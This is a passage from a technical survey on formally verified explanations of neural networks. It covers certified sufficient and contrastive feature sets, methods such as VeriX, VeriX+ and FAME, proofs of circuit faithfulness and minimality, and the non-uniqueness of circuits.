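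Earlier competitions had this problem because they applied a tolerance to the constraints. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output breaks the claim exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any program that answered "verified" is wrong. If the output falls short of breaking the claim by no more than 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but its answer can't count against a program that reported a proof.

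In the example, both programs would get their points and the proof would stand. The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so a counterexample very close to the limit could pass on one machine and fail on another. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise.

### What to publish

Suppose a paper claims that a circuit's output stays within 0.1 of the full network's for every input in a region. For others to check this, the paper should include the network's weights, the exact region, the values that replace the components outside the circuit, and the tolerance. The competition's formats can express much of this. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, allows statements about more than one network, which are necessary for comparing a circuit with its model.

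A paper that reports a verification result should include the proof log and name the checker that accepted it. If the verifier can't produce a log, the next best evidence is the same result from a second verifier with separate code, along with tests on problems whose answers are known. The paper should give any counterexamples as exact inputs and list cases that timed out as undecided. If the claim is about a deployed model, the paper should also include the numerical precision, software versions, hardware and batch size.

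Checking an optimal tree or rule list requires the table of yes-or-no features that the solver received. Anyone who also has the penalty, any size limit and the solver's final lower bound can run another exact solver on the same problem and compare the optimal values.

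## Certified explanations of single predictions

Network verifiers can also help to explain a single prediction, by proving that some features of the input are enough to force it.

### Sufficient and contrastive sets

Take a model with three yes-or-no features that computes

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃)

At the input (1, 1, 1), the prediction is 1. If x₁ and x₂ stay at 1, the prediction stays at 1 whatever x₃ is, so {1, 2} is a sufficient explanation, as is {1, 3}. Both are minimal because freeing either feature in the set would allow the prediction to change. Researchers also call minimal sufficient sets abductive explanations or prime implicant explanations, according to *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026).

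A contrastive set is a set of features whose values can be changed to change the prediction while all other features stay fixed. Here {1} is contrastive because setting x₁ to 0 changes the prediction. The set {2, 3} is also contrastive because setting both x₂ and x₃ to 0 changes the prediction, although changing x₂ alone does not.

Each family of sets determines the other through hitting sets. A hitting set of a family shares at least one member with every set in it. Here, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are the minimal hitting sets of {1} and {2, 3}, and vice versa. If an explanation contained neither 2 nor 3, both features would be free and the prediction could change. A sufficient explanation must therefore hit {2, 3} and, by the same reasoning, every other contrastive set. Any set that hits them all is sufficient, because the features it leaves free never include a whole contrastive set.

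This duality holds for classifiers in general. Huang and Marques-Silva trace it in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) to earlier work on diagnosing system faults. Marques-Silva's *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature is in some minimal sufficient explanation exactly when it is in some minimal contrastive set. The explanation {1, 2} leaves out x₃, but x₃ is in {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and it decides the prediction when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. A single explanation that omits a feature therefore doesn't prove that the model ignores that feature.

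### Greedy deletion

The usual way to find a minimal explanation is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time. At each step, a verifier checks whether the prediction can change if the next feature varies together with all those already freed. The feature stays in the explanation if the prediction can change, and is freed otherwise.

For f, we first try freeing x₁. The prediction can then change, so we keep x₁ fixed. Freeing x₂ can't change the prediction because x₃ is still fixed at 1, so we leave x₂ free. If we also freed x₃, x₂ and x₃ could both be 0, which would change the prediction, so we keep x₃ fixed. The resulting explanation is {1, 3}.

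One pass is enough to make the explanation minimal. We kept a feature only if freeing it, along with the features already freed, could change the prediction. The features already freed stay free, so freeing the kept feature later could still change the prediction.

But a minimal explanation isn't always the smallest one. For g = x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), again at (1, 1, 1), fixing x₁ alone is sufficient. If the search tries x₁ first, however, it frees x₁, because x₂ and x₃ still hold the prediction at 1. It must then keep x₂ and x₃ fixed, so it returns {2, 3}. The size of the explanation can therefore depend on the order in which the search tries the features.

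Contrastive sets give a lower bound on the smallest possible size. Every explanation must hit all of them, so it has at least as many features as the smallest set that hits the ones found so far. In *Towards Formal XAI* (2022), Bassan and Katz compute this bound from contrastive sets of one or two features. A feature that is contrastive by itself must be in every explanation. The remaining pairs form a graph, with a line between the two features of each pair, and every explanation must include at least one end of each line. The smallest set that does so is a minimum vertex cover, so

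smallest explanation ≥ (number of single contrastive features) + (size of the minimum vertex cover)

For f, the bound is 1 + 1 = 2, which proves that no explanation is smaller than {1, 3}. For g, the contrastive pairs are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Feature 1 covers both, so the bound is 1, which does not rule out an explanation smaller than {2, 3}. As in branch and bound, the greedy result serves as an incumbent, and the search for a smaller explanation can stop when the bound equals the incumbent's size.

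### Unnecessary conditions in a decision tree

Decision trees need this analysis too, because the path from the root to a leaf, which seems to explain the prediction, can contain conditions that make no difference to it.

Suppose a lender's decision tree first checks whether an applicant owns a house and approves anyone who does. It then checks whether the remaining applicants have savings, approving those who do and rejecting those who don't. An applicant with savings but no house follows the path "no house, savings". Savings alone are sufficient for approval, because the tree would also have approved the applicant if they had owned a house. The path could even suggest that not owning a house helped. No smaller tree makes the same predictions, so a certificate of optimality doesn't rule out unnecessary conditions in a path.

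Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva give a fast test for unnecessary conditions in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020). It drops a condition and checks every path that leads to a different prediction. If each path still contradicts one of the remaining conditions, the dropped condition was unnecessary. In the lender's tree, the only path to rejection requires having no savings, which contradicts "savings", so we can drop "no house". The running time grows at most with the square of the tree's size. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) considers trees in which one branch can accept several values of a feature.

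### VeriX and VeriX+

For a network, each step of greedy deletion is a verification problem. The verifier must prove that the predicted class stays the same when the free features vary by up to ε and the others stay fixed. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this to image classifiers, with pixels as the features and Marabou as the verifier.

Their program changes each pixel separately and measures the effect on the network's confidence. It then tries to free the pixels one by one, starting with the least sensitive. On MNIST, where an image has 784 pixels, it kept an average of 181 with ε at 5 per cent and took 175 seconds per image. It kept 294 when it tried the pixels in random order.

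Each pixel that stays in the explanation comes with a counterexample, an image that differs from the original only in that pixel and some of the free ones but gets a different prediction. These images make it easy to check that the explanation is minimal, but confirming that it is sufficient depends on the verifier's proofs.

When the verifier returns "unknown", the program keeps the pixel, so the explanation is still sufficient but may be larger than necessary. With a verifier that computes bounds without splitting, the average MNIST explanation grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

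*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which mainly changes the order and number of verification queries. For each pixel, VeriX+ uses bound propagation to compute how low the predicted class's score could fall if only that pixel varied by ε. It first tests the pixels that could lower the score least. It also tests pixels in batches. If it can prove that the prediction can't change with half of the remaining pixels free, it frees that half with a single proof. Otherwise, it splits the batch and tries again. For a given order, this produces the same explanation as testing the pixels individually.

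The verifier also has to compare the predicted class with every other class. VeriX+ starts with those to which the network assigns the highest probability, since a counterexample, if one exists, usually comes from one of them.

The table shows averages for images whose prediction could change within ε. The value of ε was 5 per cent for MNIST and 1 per cent for GTSRB and CIFAR-10. GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs, and its images, like those in CIFAR-10, have 1,024 pixels.

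| Network | VeriX, pixels kept | VeriX, time | VeriX+, pixels kept | VeriX+, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 92 s | 180 | 28 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 439 s | 101 | 42 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 | 615 s | 334 | 150 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 s | 356 | 251 s |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 438 s | 466 | 239 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 s | 554 | 371 s |

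These networks are very small. The fully connected ones for MNIST and GTSRB have just 20 hidden neurons. Neither program looks for the smallest explanation, which would require searching an exponential number of minimal ones.

### Merging neurons

The method in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* runs most of the verification queries on a smaller network. It builds this network by merging neurons that behave alike in the region and widening the outputs into ranges that always contain the original network's outputs. As with any relaxation, properties proved for the smaller network also hold for the original, so an explanation that is sufficient for the smaller network is sufficient for the original too.

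A simplified example has three input features, three hidden neurons and two classes, and the network predicts class 2. With features 2 and 3 fixed and all hidden neurons merged, the score for class 1 lies in the range 12–28 and the score for class 2 in the range 31–59, so the two features are sufficient. With only feature 3 fixed, the ranges are 4–28 and 17–59. These overlap, so the merged network can't show whether feature 3 alone is sufficient. Merging only two of the neurons narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that it is.

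When the ranges overlap, the program looks for a counterexample and runs the original network on it. If that network's prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the program restores some of the merged neurons, starting from 10 per cent of the original number and adding 10 percentage points at a time.

The final explanation is the same as with greedy deletion on the full network. The average time to explain one image fell from 208 to 122 seconds for an MNIST network with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, from 31 to 20 minutes for a CIFAR-10 network, and from 6.5 to 2.8 hours for a GTSRB network. Stopping early gives an explanation that is sufficient but not minimal. After 10,000 seconds on GTSRB, the explanation still contained 231 pixels on average, compared with 502 for ordinary greedy deletion.

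The experiment also tested two popular sampling methods, Anchors and SIS. Anchors took about a second or less per image, but only 25 per cent of its explanations were sufficient on MNIST, 17 per cent on GTSRB and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. SIS did worse on all three.

### Freeing pixels in batches

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing an order in advance. Testing all pixels separately and freeing every one that passes would be invalid. In the model f, for example, x₂ and x₃ each pass on their own, but freeing both can change the prediction.

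FAME instead uses the linear bounds from CROWN, which limit how much each pixel can help a rival class. These amounts add up, so the program can free a group of pixels as long as their total stays within the predicted class's lead. In an example from the paper, the lead is 10 over the first rival and 20 over the second:

| Pixel | Most it can help rival 1 | Most it can help rival 2 | Larger share of a lead |
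|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| B | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| C | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME first frees C, because it uses up the smallest share of either lead, and then A. Together, they can reduce the two leads by at most 5 and 11. Freeing B too would raise the first total to 12, more than the lead of 10, so B stays fixed for now.

The first bounds are often loose because CROWN computes them as if many pixels could vary at once. FAME therefore limits how many additional pixels may vary, recomputes the bounds, frees another batch and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels one at a time, still using CROWN. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to these bounds, so an exact verifier might free more pixels.

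The paper compares FAME with VeriX+ on four of the small networks described above:

| Network | VeriX+, pixels kept | VeriX+, time | FAME, pixels kept | FAME, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 14 s | 225 | 9 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 57 s | 122 | 6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56 s | 333 | 5 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7 s |

FAME can return fewer pixels than VeriX+, even though VeriX+ uses an exact verifier, because testing pixels in a different order can lead to a different minimal explanation. FAME's advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage in size, which is uncertain because the VeriX+ paper reported averages of 180 and 101 pixels on the two MNIST networks with the same ε, fewer than FAME kept. Running VeriX+ on FAME's result removed about nine more pixels on the convolutional MNIST network and at most one on the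 others.

FAME also produced explanations for ResNet-2B, a CIFAR-10 network with two residual blocks, on which VeriX+ ran out of time or memory. The batch step took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. Boumazouza and colleagues report that this step freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. They give 241 for the complete method, although it should free at least as many as the batch step. By either figure, the explanations kept more than half of the pixels on average.

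### Smallest explanations for additive models

A neural additive model has a separate small network for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model predicts yes if the total is zero or more. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) shows that this structure makes it possible to find the smallest explanation with few verification queries.

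Suppose the total is 4.5 and four features can lower it by at most 1, 1, 2 and 4 within the domain. If we free the last feature first, the total could fall to 0.5. Freeing any other feature could then make it negative, so we have to keep three fixed. If we start with the features that can lower the total least, we can free the first three, which together lower it by at most 4, and keep only one fixed. No explanation can be smaller, because fixing no features would allow the total to fall to −3.5.

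The program uses a verifier to bound the worst drop for each feature, just closely enough to rank the features. It then finds the cut-off by binary search, so with 1,000 features it needs about ten queries on the whole model instead of 1,000. Greedy deletion can't use binary search on an ordinary network, because there is no single ranking that determines which features to free first.

The table compares this method with greedy deletion, which tried the least sensitive features first:

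| Dataset | Smallest explanation, features | Time | Greedy deletion, features | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 | 36 s | 16.3 | 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.8 | 133 s | 3.8 | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 | 318 s | 9.5 | 250 s |

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds, but α,β-CROWN confirmed just 31 per cent of the resulting explanations as sufficient on CREDIT and 25 per cent on FICO HELOC.

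However, each feature in an additive model contributes separately, so the model can't represent the XOR pattern from the section on decision trees, in which the effect of one feature depends on the other.

### Explanations that keep too much

An explanation with 356 of 1,024 pixels is hardly concise. Explanations can be this large partly because a network's prediction can depend on what is absent from the image. For a handwritten 2, VeriX keeps pixels in the black background as well as in the digit, because turning some of them white could change the prediction to a 0 or a 3. A person might leave out the background pixels, but the explanation would then no longer be sufficient.

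On the traffic signs, 93 per cent of the pixels in the explanations from *Explaining, Fast and Slow* lay within the area that annotators had marked as the sign, compared with 60 per cent for Anchors. The certified explanations therefore focus on the relevant object, but this does not show that they help people understand the prediction better. The VeriX+ paper leaves usefulness to humans for future work.

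The size of an explanation can be informative even if its pixels are hard to interpret. On the fully connected MNIST network, Wu and colleagues found that VeriX+ explanations contained an average of 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. A classifier that used explanation size and the network's confidence told correct from incorrect predictions 82 per cent of the time on a balanced set of MNIST images.

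### Choosing a realistic domain

The size also depends on ε. With the merging method on MNIST, the average explanation had 59 pixels when each free pixel could change by 0.007, 153 at 0.010 and 219 at 0.012. If ε is small enough, the prediction can't change and the explanation is empty. Wu and colleagues suggest showing users how the VeriX explanation changes with ε so they can choose a value for their purpose.

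No value of ε makes the domain realistic. It includes images that cameras rarely produce, in which every free pixel changes independently, and excludes ordinary changes such as a shifted or rotated sign. Letting the free features take any value covers those changes but adds far more meaningless images. A pixel may then stay in the explanation only because of a counterexample that would never occur.

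For text, La Malfa and colleagues used a more natural domain in 2021, in which each free word can change only to a word from a fixed list of similar ones. One can also restrict the domain to inputs that could occur in practice. Suppose that x₂ in the model f records whether an applicant has a salary, x₃ records whether they have a pension, and every real applicant has at least one of the two. Then x₁ alone is sufficient for all real applicants. Such an in-distribution explanation requires an exact description of the possible inputs, which may be feasible for a table of applicants but is much harder for photographs.

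A probabilistic explanation tolerates some exceptions. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, measure the fraction of the free features' possible value combinations that preserve the prediction. With only x₁ fixed in f, three of the four combinations of x₂ and x₃ preserve it, so {1} would be an acceptable explanation at a threshold of 70 per cent but not at 80. An exact count is still a proof, though of a weaker claim, and counting is usually harder than checking that there are no exceptions. Estimating the fraction from samples is easier, but the result then depends partly on which samples are drawn. The fraction can also mislead if the rare combinations are the ones that matter.

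### The same explanation for different mechanisms

Sufficiency depends only on a model's inputs and outputs. One network could compute f by taking the larger of x₂ and x₃ and then the smaller of that number and x₁. Another could test whether 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 3. The two networks agree on every yes-or-no input, so they have exactly the same sufficient explanations even though they compute f differently.

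For some purposes, an explanation doesn't need to show how the network works internally. Wu, Wu and Barrett discuss a model that diagnoses skin conditions. If the features describing a patient's lesions are enough to guarantee the diagnosis while skin tone can take any value, then skin tone can't change that patient's diagnosis. Proving how the network reaches the diagnosis requires holding some of its internal components fixed and letting others vary, instead of doing this with its inputs.

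## Circuits with proved faithfulness and minimality

Hadad and colleagues apply greedy deletion to a network's components, such as neurons or convolutional filters, instead of its input features. They remove a component only if a verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still agrees with the full network on every input in a region.

### Two copies in one model

A verifier bounds the output of a single network, but faithfulness compares the outputs of two, the full network and the circuit. Hadad and colleagues therefore copy the circuit, set the components outside it to their patch values, and join the copy to the full network at the input. The resulting network runs both on the same input and outputs both sets of scores, so the verifier, α,β-CROWN, can bound the difference between them.

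The four-neuron network from the opening section shows why the shared input matters:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 2) − 8·ReLU(x − 2.5) + 4·ReLU(x − 3)

The circuit keeps the first neuron and sets the other three to zero. For x between 0 and 2, the network and the circuit both output values between 0 and 2. From these separate bounds, we could conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 2. In the joined network, both outputs equal the same x, so the difference is x − x = 0.

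A circuit C is input-robust on a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

|f_C(x | outside = a) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z

Here f_C is the circuit's output and a is a fixed set of patch values for the components outside the circuit. Z can consist of several separate boxes, each around a different image.

The experiments used four small networks. One classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, one MNIST digits and one GTSRB traffic signs. The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from an image of the runway. Each circuit had to work in the boxes around three images, with the components outside the circuit set to zero. The sampling method used the same greedy deletion but checked only the three images themselves. The table gives average sizes and times. The largest change allowed to each pixel is ε.

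| Dataset | Components | ε | δ | Sampled circuit | Time | Held throughout the region | Certified circuit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 34 neurons | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

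All the certified circuits stayed faithful throughout their regions, because the verifier had proved every deletion safe. On average, they needed only one to three more components than the sampled circuits. But three images are a very small sample, so a sampling method that also tried altered images would probably have done better.

The certified circuits grow quickly as the region gets larger. On MNIST, they kept 14.5 of the 34 neurons at ε = 0.005 and 28.8 at ε = 0.05. On TaxiNet, they kept 7.9 of the eight filters at ε = 0.01. Part of this growth may come from the verifier, which was limited to 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. As in VeriX, a component stays in the circuit if the verifier can't settle its query.

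For the classifiers, the tolerance applies only to the score of the correct class. If the full network gives a handwritten 7 a score of 8 for "7" and 5 for "1", a circuit that gives 6 and 9 is within a tolerance of 2 but predicts a 1. Hadad and colleagues also tried two other criteria on MNIST. The first required the correct class to keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, and 73 per cent of the sampled circuits met this criterion throughout their regions. The second required all ten scores to stay within 4 of the original. Only 6 per cent of the sampled circuits met it throughout their regions, and the certified circuits kept 28 neurons.

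### Patch values from a whole region

Setting outside components to zero can put a network in a state that no real input produces. Hadad and colleagues therefore also certify circuits against every set of patch values that the network can produce on a region. Let h(z) be the values of the outside components when the full network runs on input z. A circuit is patching-robust at an input x if

|f_C(x | outside = h(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

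In the four-neuron example, the circuit passes at x = 1 with no error if z ranges from 0 to 2, because the outside neurons are all off in that range. If z ranges from 0 to 4, z can be 2.5. The outside neurons then add 2, and the circuit outputs 3 instead of 1.

To check this property, the verifier again uses two copies of the network, but with separate inputs. One copy runs the full network on z and passes its activations from outside the circuit to the other, which runs the circuit on x. The verifier lets z vary and compares the circuit's output with the known value f(x).

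The table shows how often circuits passed this stricter test when they were found by patching components with zero or with their average activation. It excludes cases where the verifier timed out.

| Dataset | ε | δ | Zero-patching, held | Mean-patching, held | Certified circuit | Time | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.6 of 72 | 5,409 s | 31% |
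| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.5 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 of 34 | 715 s | 12% |
| GTSRB | 0.005 | 2 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 34.3 of 48 | 2,907 s | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 0.92 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.4 of 8 | 176 s | 2% |

The CIFAR-10 circuits keep 91 per cent of the filters, so they hardly simplify the network.

On MNIST, the certified circuits had 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005, while those found with zero-patching had 20. The certified circuits can be smaller because their patch values come from images almost identical to the one in question, so the components outside the circuit still carry most of their information about it. If the region shrank to the image itself, those components would keep their exact original values, and even an empty circuit would pass. In experiments on language models, researchers often take patch values from prompts with different content to remove this information.

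### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, but "smallest" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, as do v₄ and v₅, so the network outputs x₂. A circuit leaves some components out of the XOR and is faithful if it still outputs x₂ for every input.

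| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components would break it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component would break it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components would break it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

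The full network is only quasi-minimal because it needs v₁ but not v₆. In the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃, removing either v₂ or v₃ leaves an unmatched copy of x₁, but removing both leaves v₁, which works alone. The circuit v₂, v₄ computes x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂), which is x₂, and neither component can do this alone. (The paper's own example of a quasi-minimal circuit, v₁ to v₅, is in fact locally minimal too.)

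Stronger guarantees generally require more checks. For a network with 34 components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about six checks, while one pass of greedy deletion takes 34. Repeating the passes until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but could take 595 checks.

### When adding a component breaks a circuit

Greedy deletion does badly on the XOR network. It can remove v₆, but removing any other component by itself changes the output, so it returns five components when one would do. Repeating the passes doesn't help. Another of the paper's examples has the same problem:

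f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, for x between 0 and 1

The two ReLUs cancel, so the last term is enough. But removing only one ReLU changes the output, and greedy deletion keeps all three terms.

With input features, one pass was enough because fixing another feature never makes a sufficient explanation fail. Circuits don't always have this property, which Hadad and colleagues call monotonicity. In the XOR network, v₁ alone is a faithful circuit, but adding v₂ makes it unfaithful.

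If monotonicity holds, one pass of greedy deletion gives a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the resulting circuit included a component v but contained a smaller faithful circuit without v. When the search tested v, the other remaining components included that whole smaller circuit. By monotonicity they were faithful too, so the search would have removed v.

Hadad and colleagues look for a test of faithfulness that is monotonic by design. They combine their two guarantees, so that the input and the patch values vary at the same time:

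|f_C(x | outside = h(z)) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in Z and every z in Z′

Z′ must contain Z. The verifier needs three copies for this: the full network on x, the full network on z, and the circuit.

When a component is added to the circuit, it takes its value from x instead of z. Because x is also in Z′, the check on the smaller circuit already covered that value as a patch. Every case for the larger circuit is therefore one that the smaller circuit has already passed, so the test is monotonic.

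This argument assumes that the components can take their values independently. If one component takes some value on an input in Z′ and another takes some value on a different input, a third input must produce both values at once. The paper calls this closure under concatenation. The network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x breaks the assumption because its two ReLUs always have the same value. With only the last term in the circuit, the two patched ReLUs cancel and the output is x, which is correct. If we add the first ReLU to the circuit, it takes its value from x while the other takes its value from z. The output is then 2x − z, which is wrong by up to 1.

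In a network with several layers, the assumption is even less plausible, because the values in one layer determine those in the next. If every pattern in the first layer could occur with every pattern in the second, the second layer would be constant. Hadad and colleagues assume closure in their experiments without checking it. Their proofs that the circuits are faithful don't depend on closure, but the stronger claims about minimality do.

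### A lower bound on circuit size

Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest faithful circuit, so Hadad and colleagues also compute a lower bound on circuit size. They use blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one.

Suppose a network adds the output of component A to the larger of the outputs of B and C. All three output x, for x between 0 and 1, and a removed component outputs zero. The full network outputs 2x. Removing A halves the output, so A is a blocking set by itself. Removing only B or only C has no effect because the other still outputs x, but removing both halves the output, so B and C together form another blocking set. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain A and at least one of B and C, so the circuit consisting of A and B is as small as possible.

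This method applies the hitting-set bound from the previous section to components instead of input features. The program removes each component, then each pair and each group of three, and records the groups whose removal breaks faithfulness. A solver then finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from every recorded group. If that set passes the faithfulness test, it is a cardinally minimal circuit. Otherwise, its size is still a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit.

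The MNIST network has 34 neurons, which gives up to 6,579 groups to test for each image. Hadad and colleagues ran these tests on 50 images, using 14 parallel processes and a limit of 30 seconds per query. No circuit from greedy deletion was smaller than the bound, some matched it, and some of the solver's sets passed the test themselves. For one image the method returned an empty circuit because the patch values alone kept the output within the tolerance, and the researchers left that case out of their results.

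The bound also depends on monotonicity. In the XOR network, removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full network. Each would therefore count as a blocking set, and the method would give a lower bound of five components for a circuit, although v₁ alone is enough.

### Stability when the examples change

Circuit discovery starts from a set of examples of the behaviour, and replacing a few of them can change the resulting circuit. *Certified Circuits* addresses this with randomised smoothing, which runs a method on many randomly altered inputs and takes a vote. It treats the set of examples as the input, deletes each example with a fixed probability p, runs any existing discovery method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times.

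The procedure certifies a component as part of the circuit if the method selects it in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and as outside the circuit if the method omits it in more than a fraction τ. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out of the circuit.

Suppose p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, and someone replaces one example. In 60 per cent of the runs, that example would have been deleted anyway, so replacing it can change a component's share of the votes by at most 0.4. A component with more than 95 per cent of the votes therefore keeps more than 55 per cent, which is still a majority. Two replacements could change the share by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which might overturn the majority. In general, a majority survives r edits if

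pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ

An edit can add, remove or replace an example.

The proof establishes slightly less than the paper's claim that the circuit is guaranteed to stay the same. After one edit, a component might have 56 per cent of the votes, which is a majority but below the 95 per cent threshold, so rerunning the whole procedure could drop it. The proof also doesn't rule out components on which the procedure abstained entering the circuit later.

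The guarantee is also statistical, because the procedure estimates each component's share of the votes from 1,000 random runs. It holds with 99.9 per cent confidence for all components together, so it isn't a certificate in the strict sense used here. But the method works on much larger models. It can reuse most of its calculations, so 1,000 runs on ResNet-101, an image classifier, took 2.4 times as long as a single run.

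For each of 100 classes of photographs, the paper found a circuit in ResNet-101 from 50 images. It then removed everything outside the circuit and counted how many images of that class the remaining network recognised. The certified circuits reached 95 per cent accuracy with 34 per cent of the channels, while circuits from the ordinary method reached at most 83 per cent with 70 per cent of the channels. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, accuracy was 94 per cent for the certified circuits and 60 per cent for the ordinary ones.

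These high scores are not evidence of faithfulness. The full network correctly classified only 78 per cent of the original images and 7 per cent of those in ImageNet-A, and a faithful circuit would have made the same mistakes. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so one that labelled every image "crocodile" would score 100 per cent on crocodiles. The high scores suggest that the circuits are biased towards their own class. Stability is not evidence of faithfulness either, since a method that returned the same arbitrary circuit for every set of examples would be perfectly stable.

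The paper tested three language tasks on GPT-2 small, including naming the recipient of a gift and completing a span of years. The certified circuits were as accurate as the ordinary ones, with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections. The guarantee covers 42 edits to a set of 100 prompts for one task and 50 for another. To achieve this, the procedure deleted each prompt with 99 per cent probability, leaving an average of one prompt per run.

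### Several circuits can pass

In the XOR network, 16 of the 64 possible circuits are faithful for every input, and five of those are subset-minimal. The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no components, yet both are faithful for every input, so a proof of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either as the explanation.

Trained networks have the same problem. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit. It found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly on the test data. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in an average of 536 consistent ways.

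Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Preferring the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

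Researchers have begun to measure the non-uniqueness of circuits in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness strong when two circuits are both faithful on a task but share few connections. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. It also found that setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with those from other inputs.

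It is less clear how much these differences matter. Makou and colleagues varied the inputs within a task and found circuits with different structures that implement the same computation. If this is common, the choice of circuit may not affect the explanation much. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. In that case, two careful auditors could give a regulator different accounts of the same model.

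Méloux and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. Any certified circuit is enough for someone who only wants a smaller network that gives nearly the same outputs in a region, but someone who wants to remove a behaviour needs to know about the alternative circuits. In the network with components A, B and C, the circuit made up of A and B is faithful and as small as possible, but disabling B changes nothing because C takes over. Language models have similar backups. In the GPT-2 circuit for naming recipients, researchers found attention heads that take over when others are disabled.

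A certificate also doesn't show what the components in a circuit do. For some of their image circuits, Hadad and colleagues looked at which parts of the picture activated each filter. In one example, the certified circuit for a bird photograph had an extra first-layer filter that responded strongly to the area containing most of the altered pixels. They suggest that this filter may make the circuit more robust, but they present this as an informal observation, not as part of the proof.

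Proving such an interpretation would require a definition of what makes it correct. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, write that no precise notion of a valid interpretation exists yet, and study when two models share an interpretation. Others avoid the question by building networks whose mechanism is known in advance. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, use small transformers trained to follow known programs, so they can compare a proposed circuit with the intended one.

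## Proving a model's accuracy from an explanation of its mechanism

We can test whether an interpretation helps to prove something about a model, even without an agreed definition of a valid interpretation. Gross and colleagues use explanations of a model's mechanism to prove how often the model is right, and call this method compact proofs.

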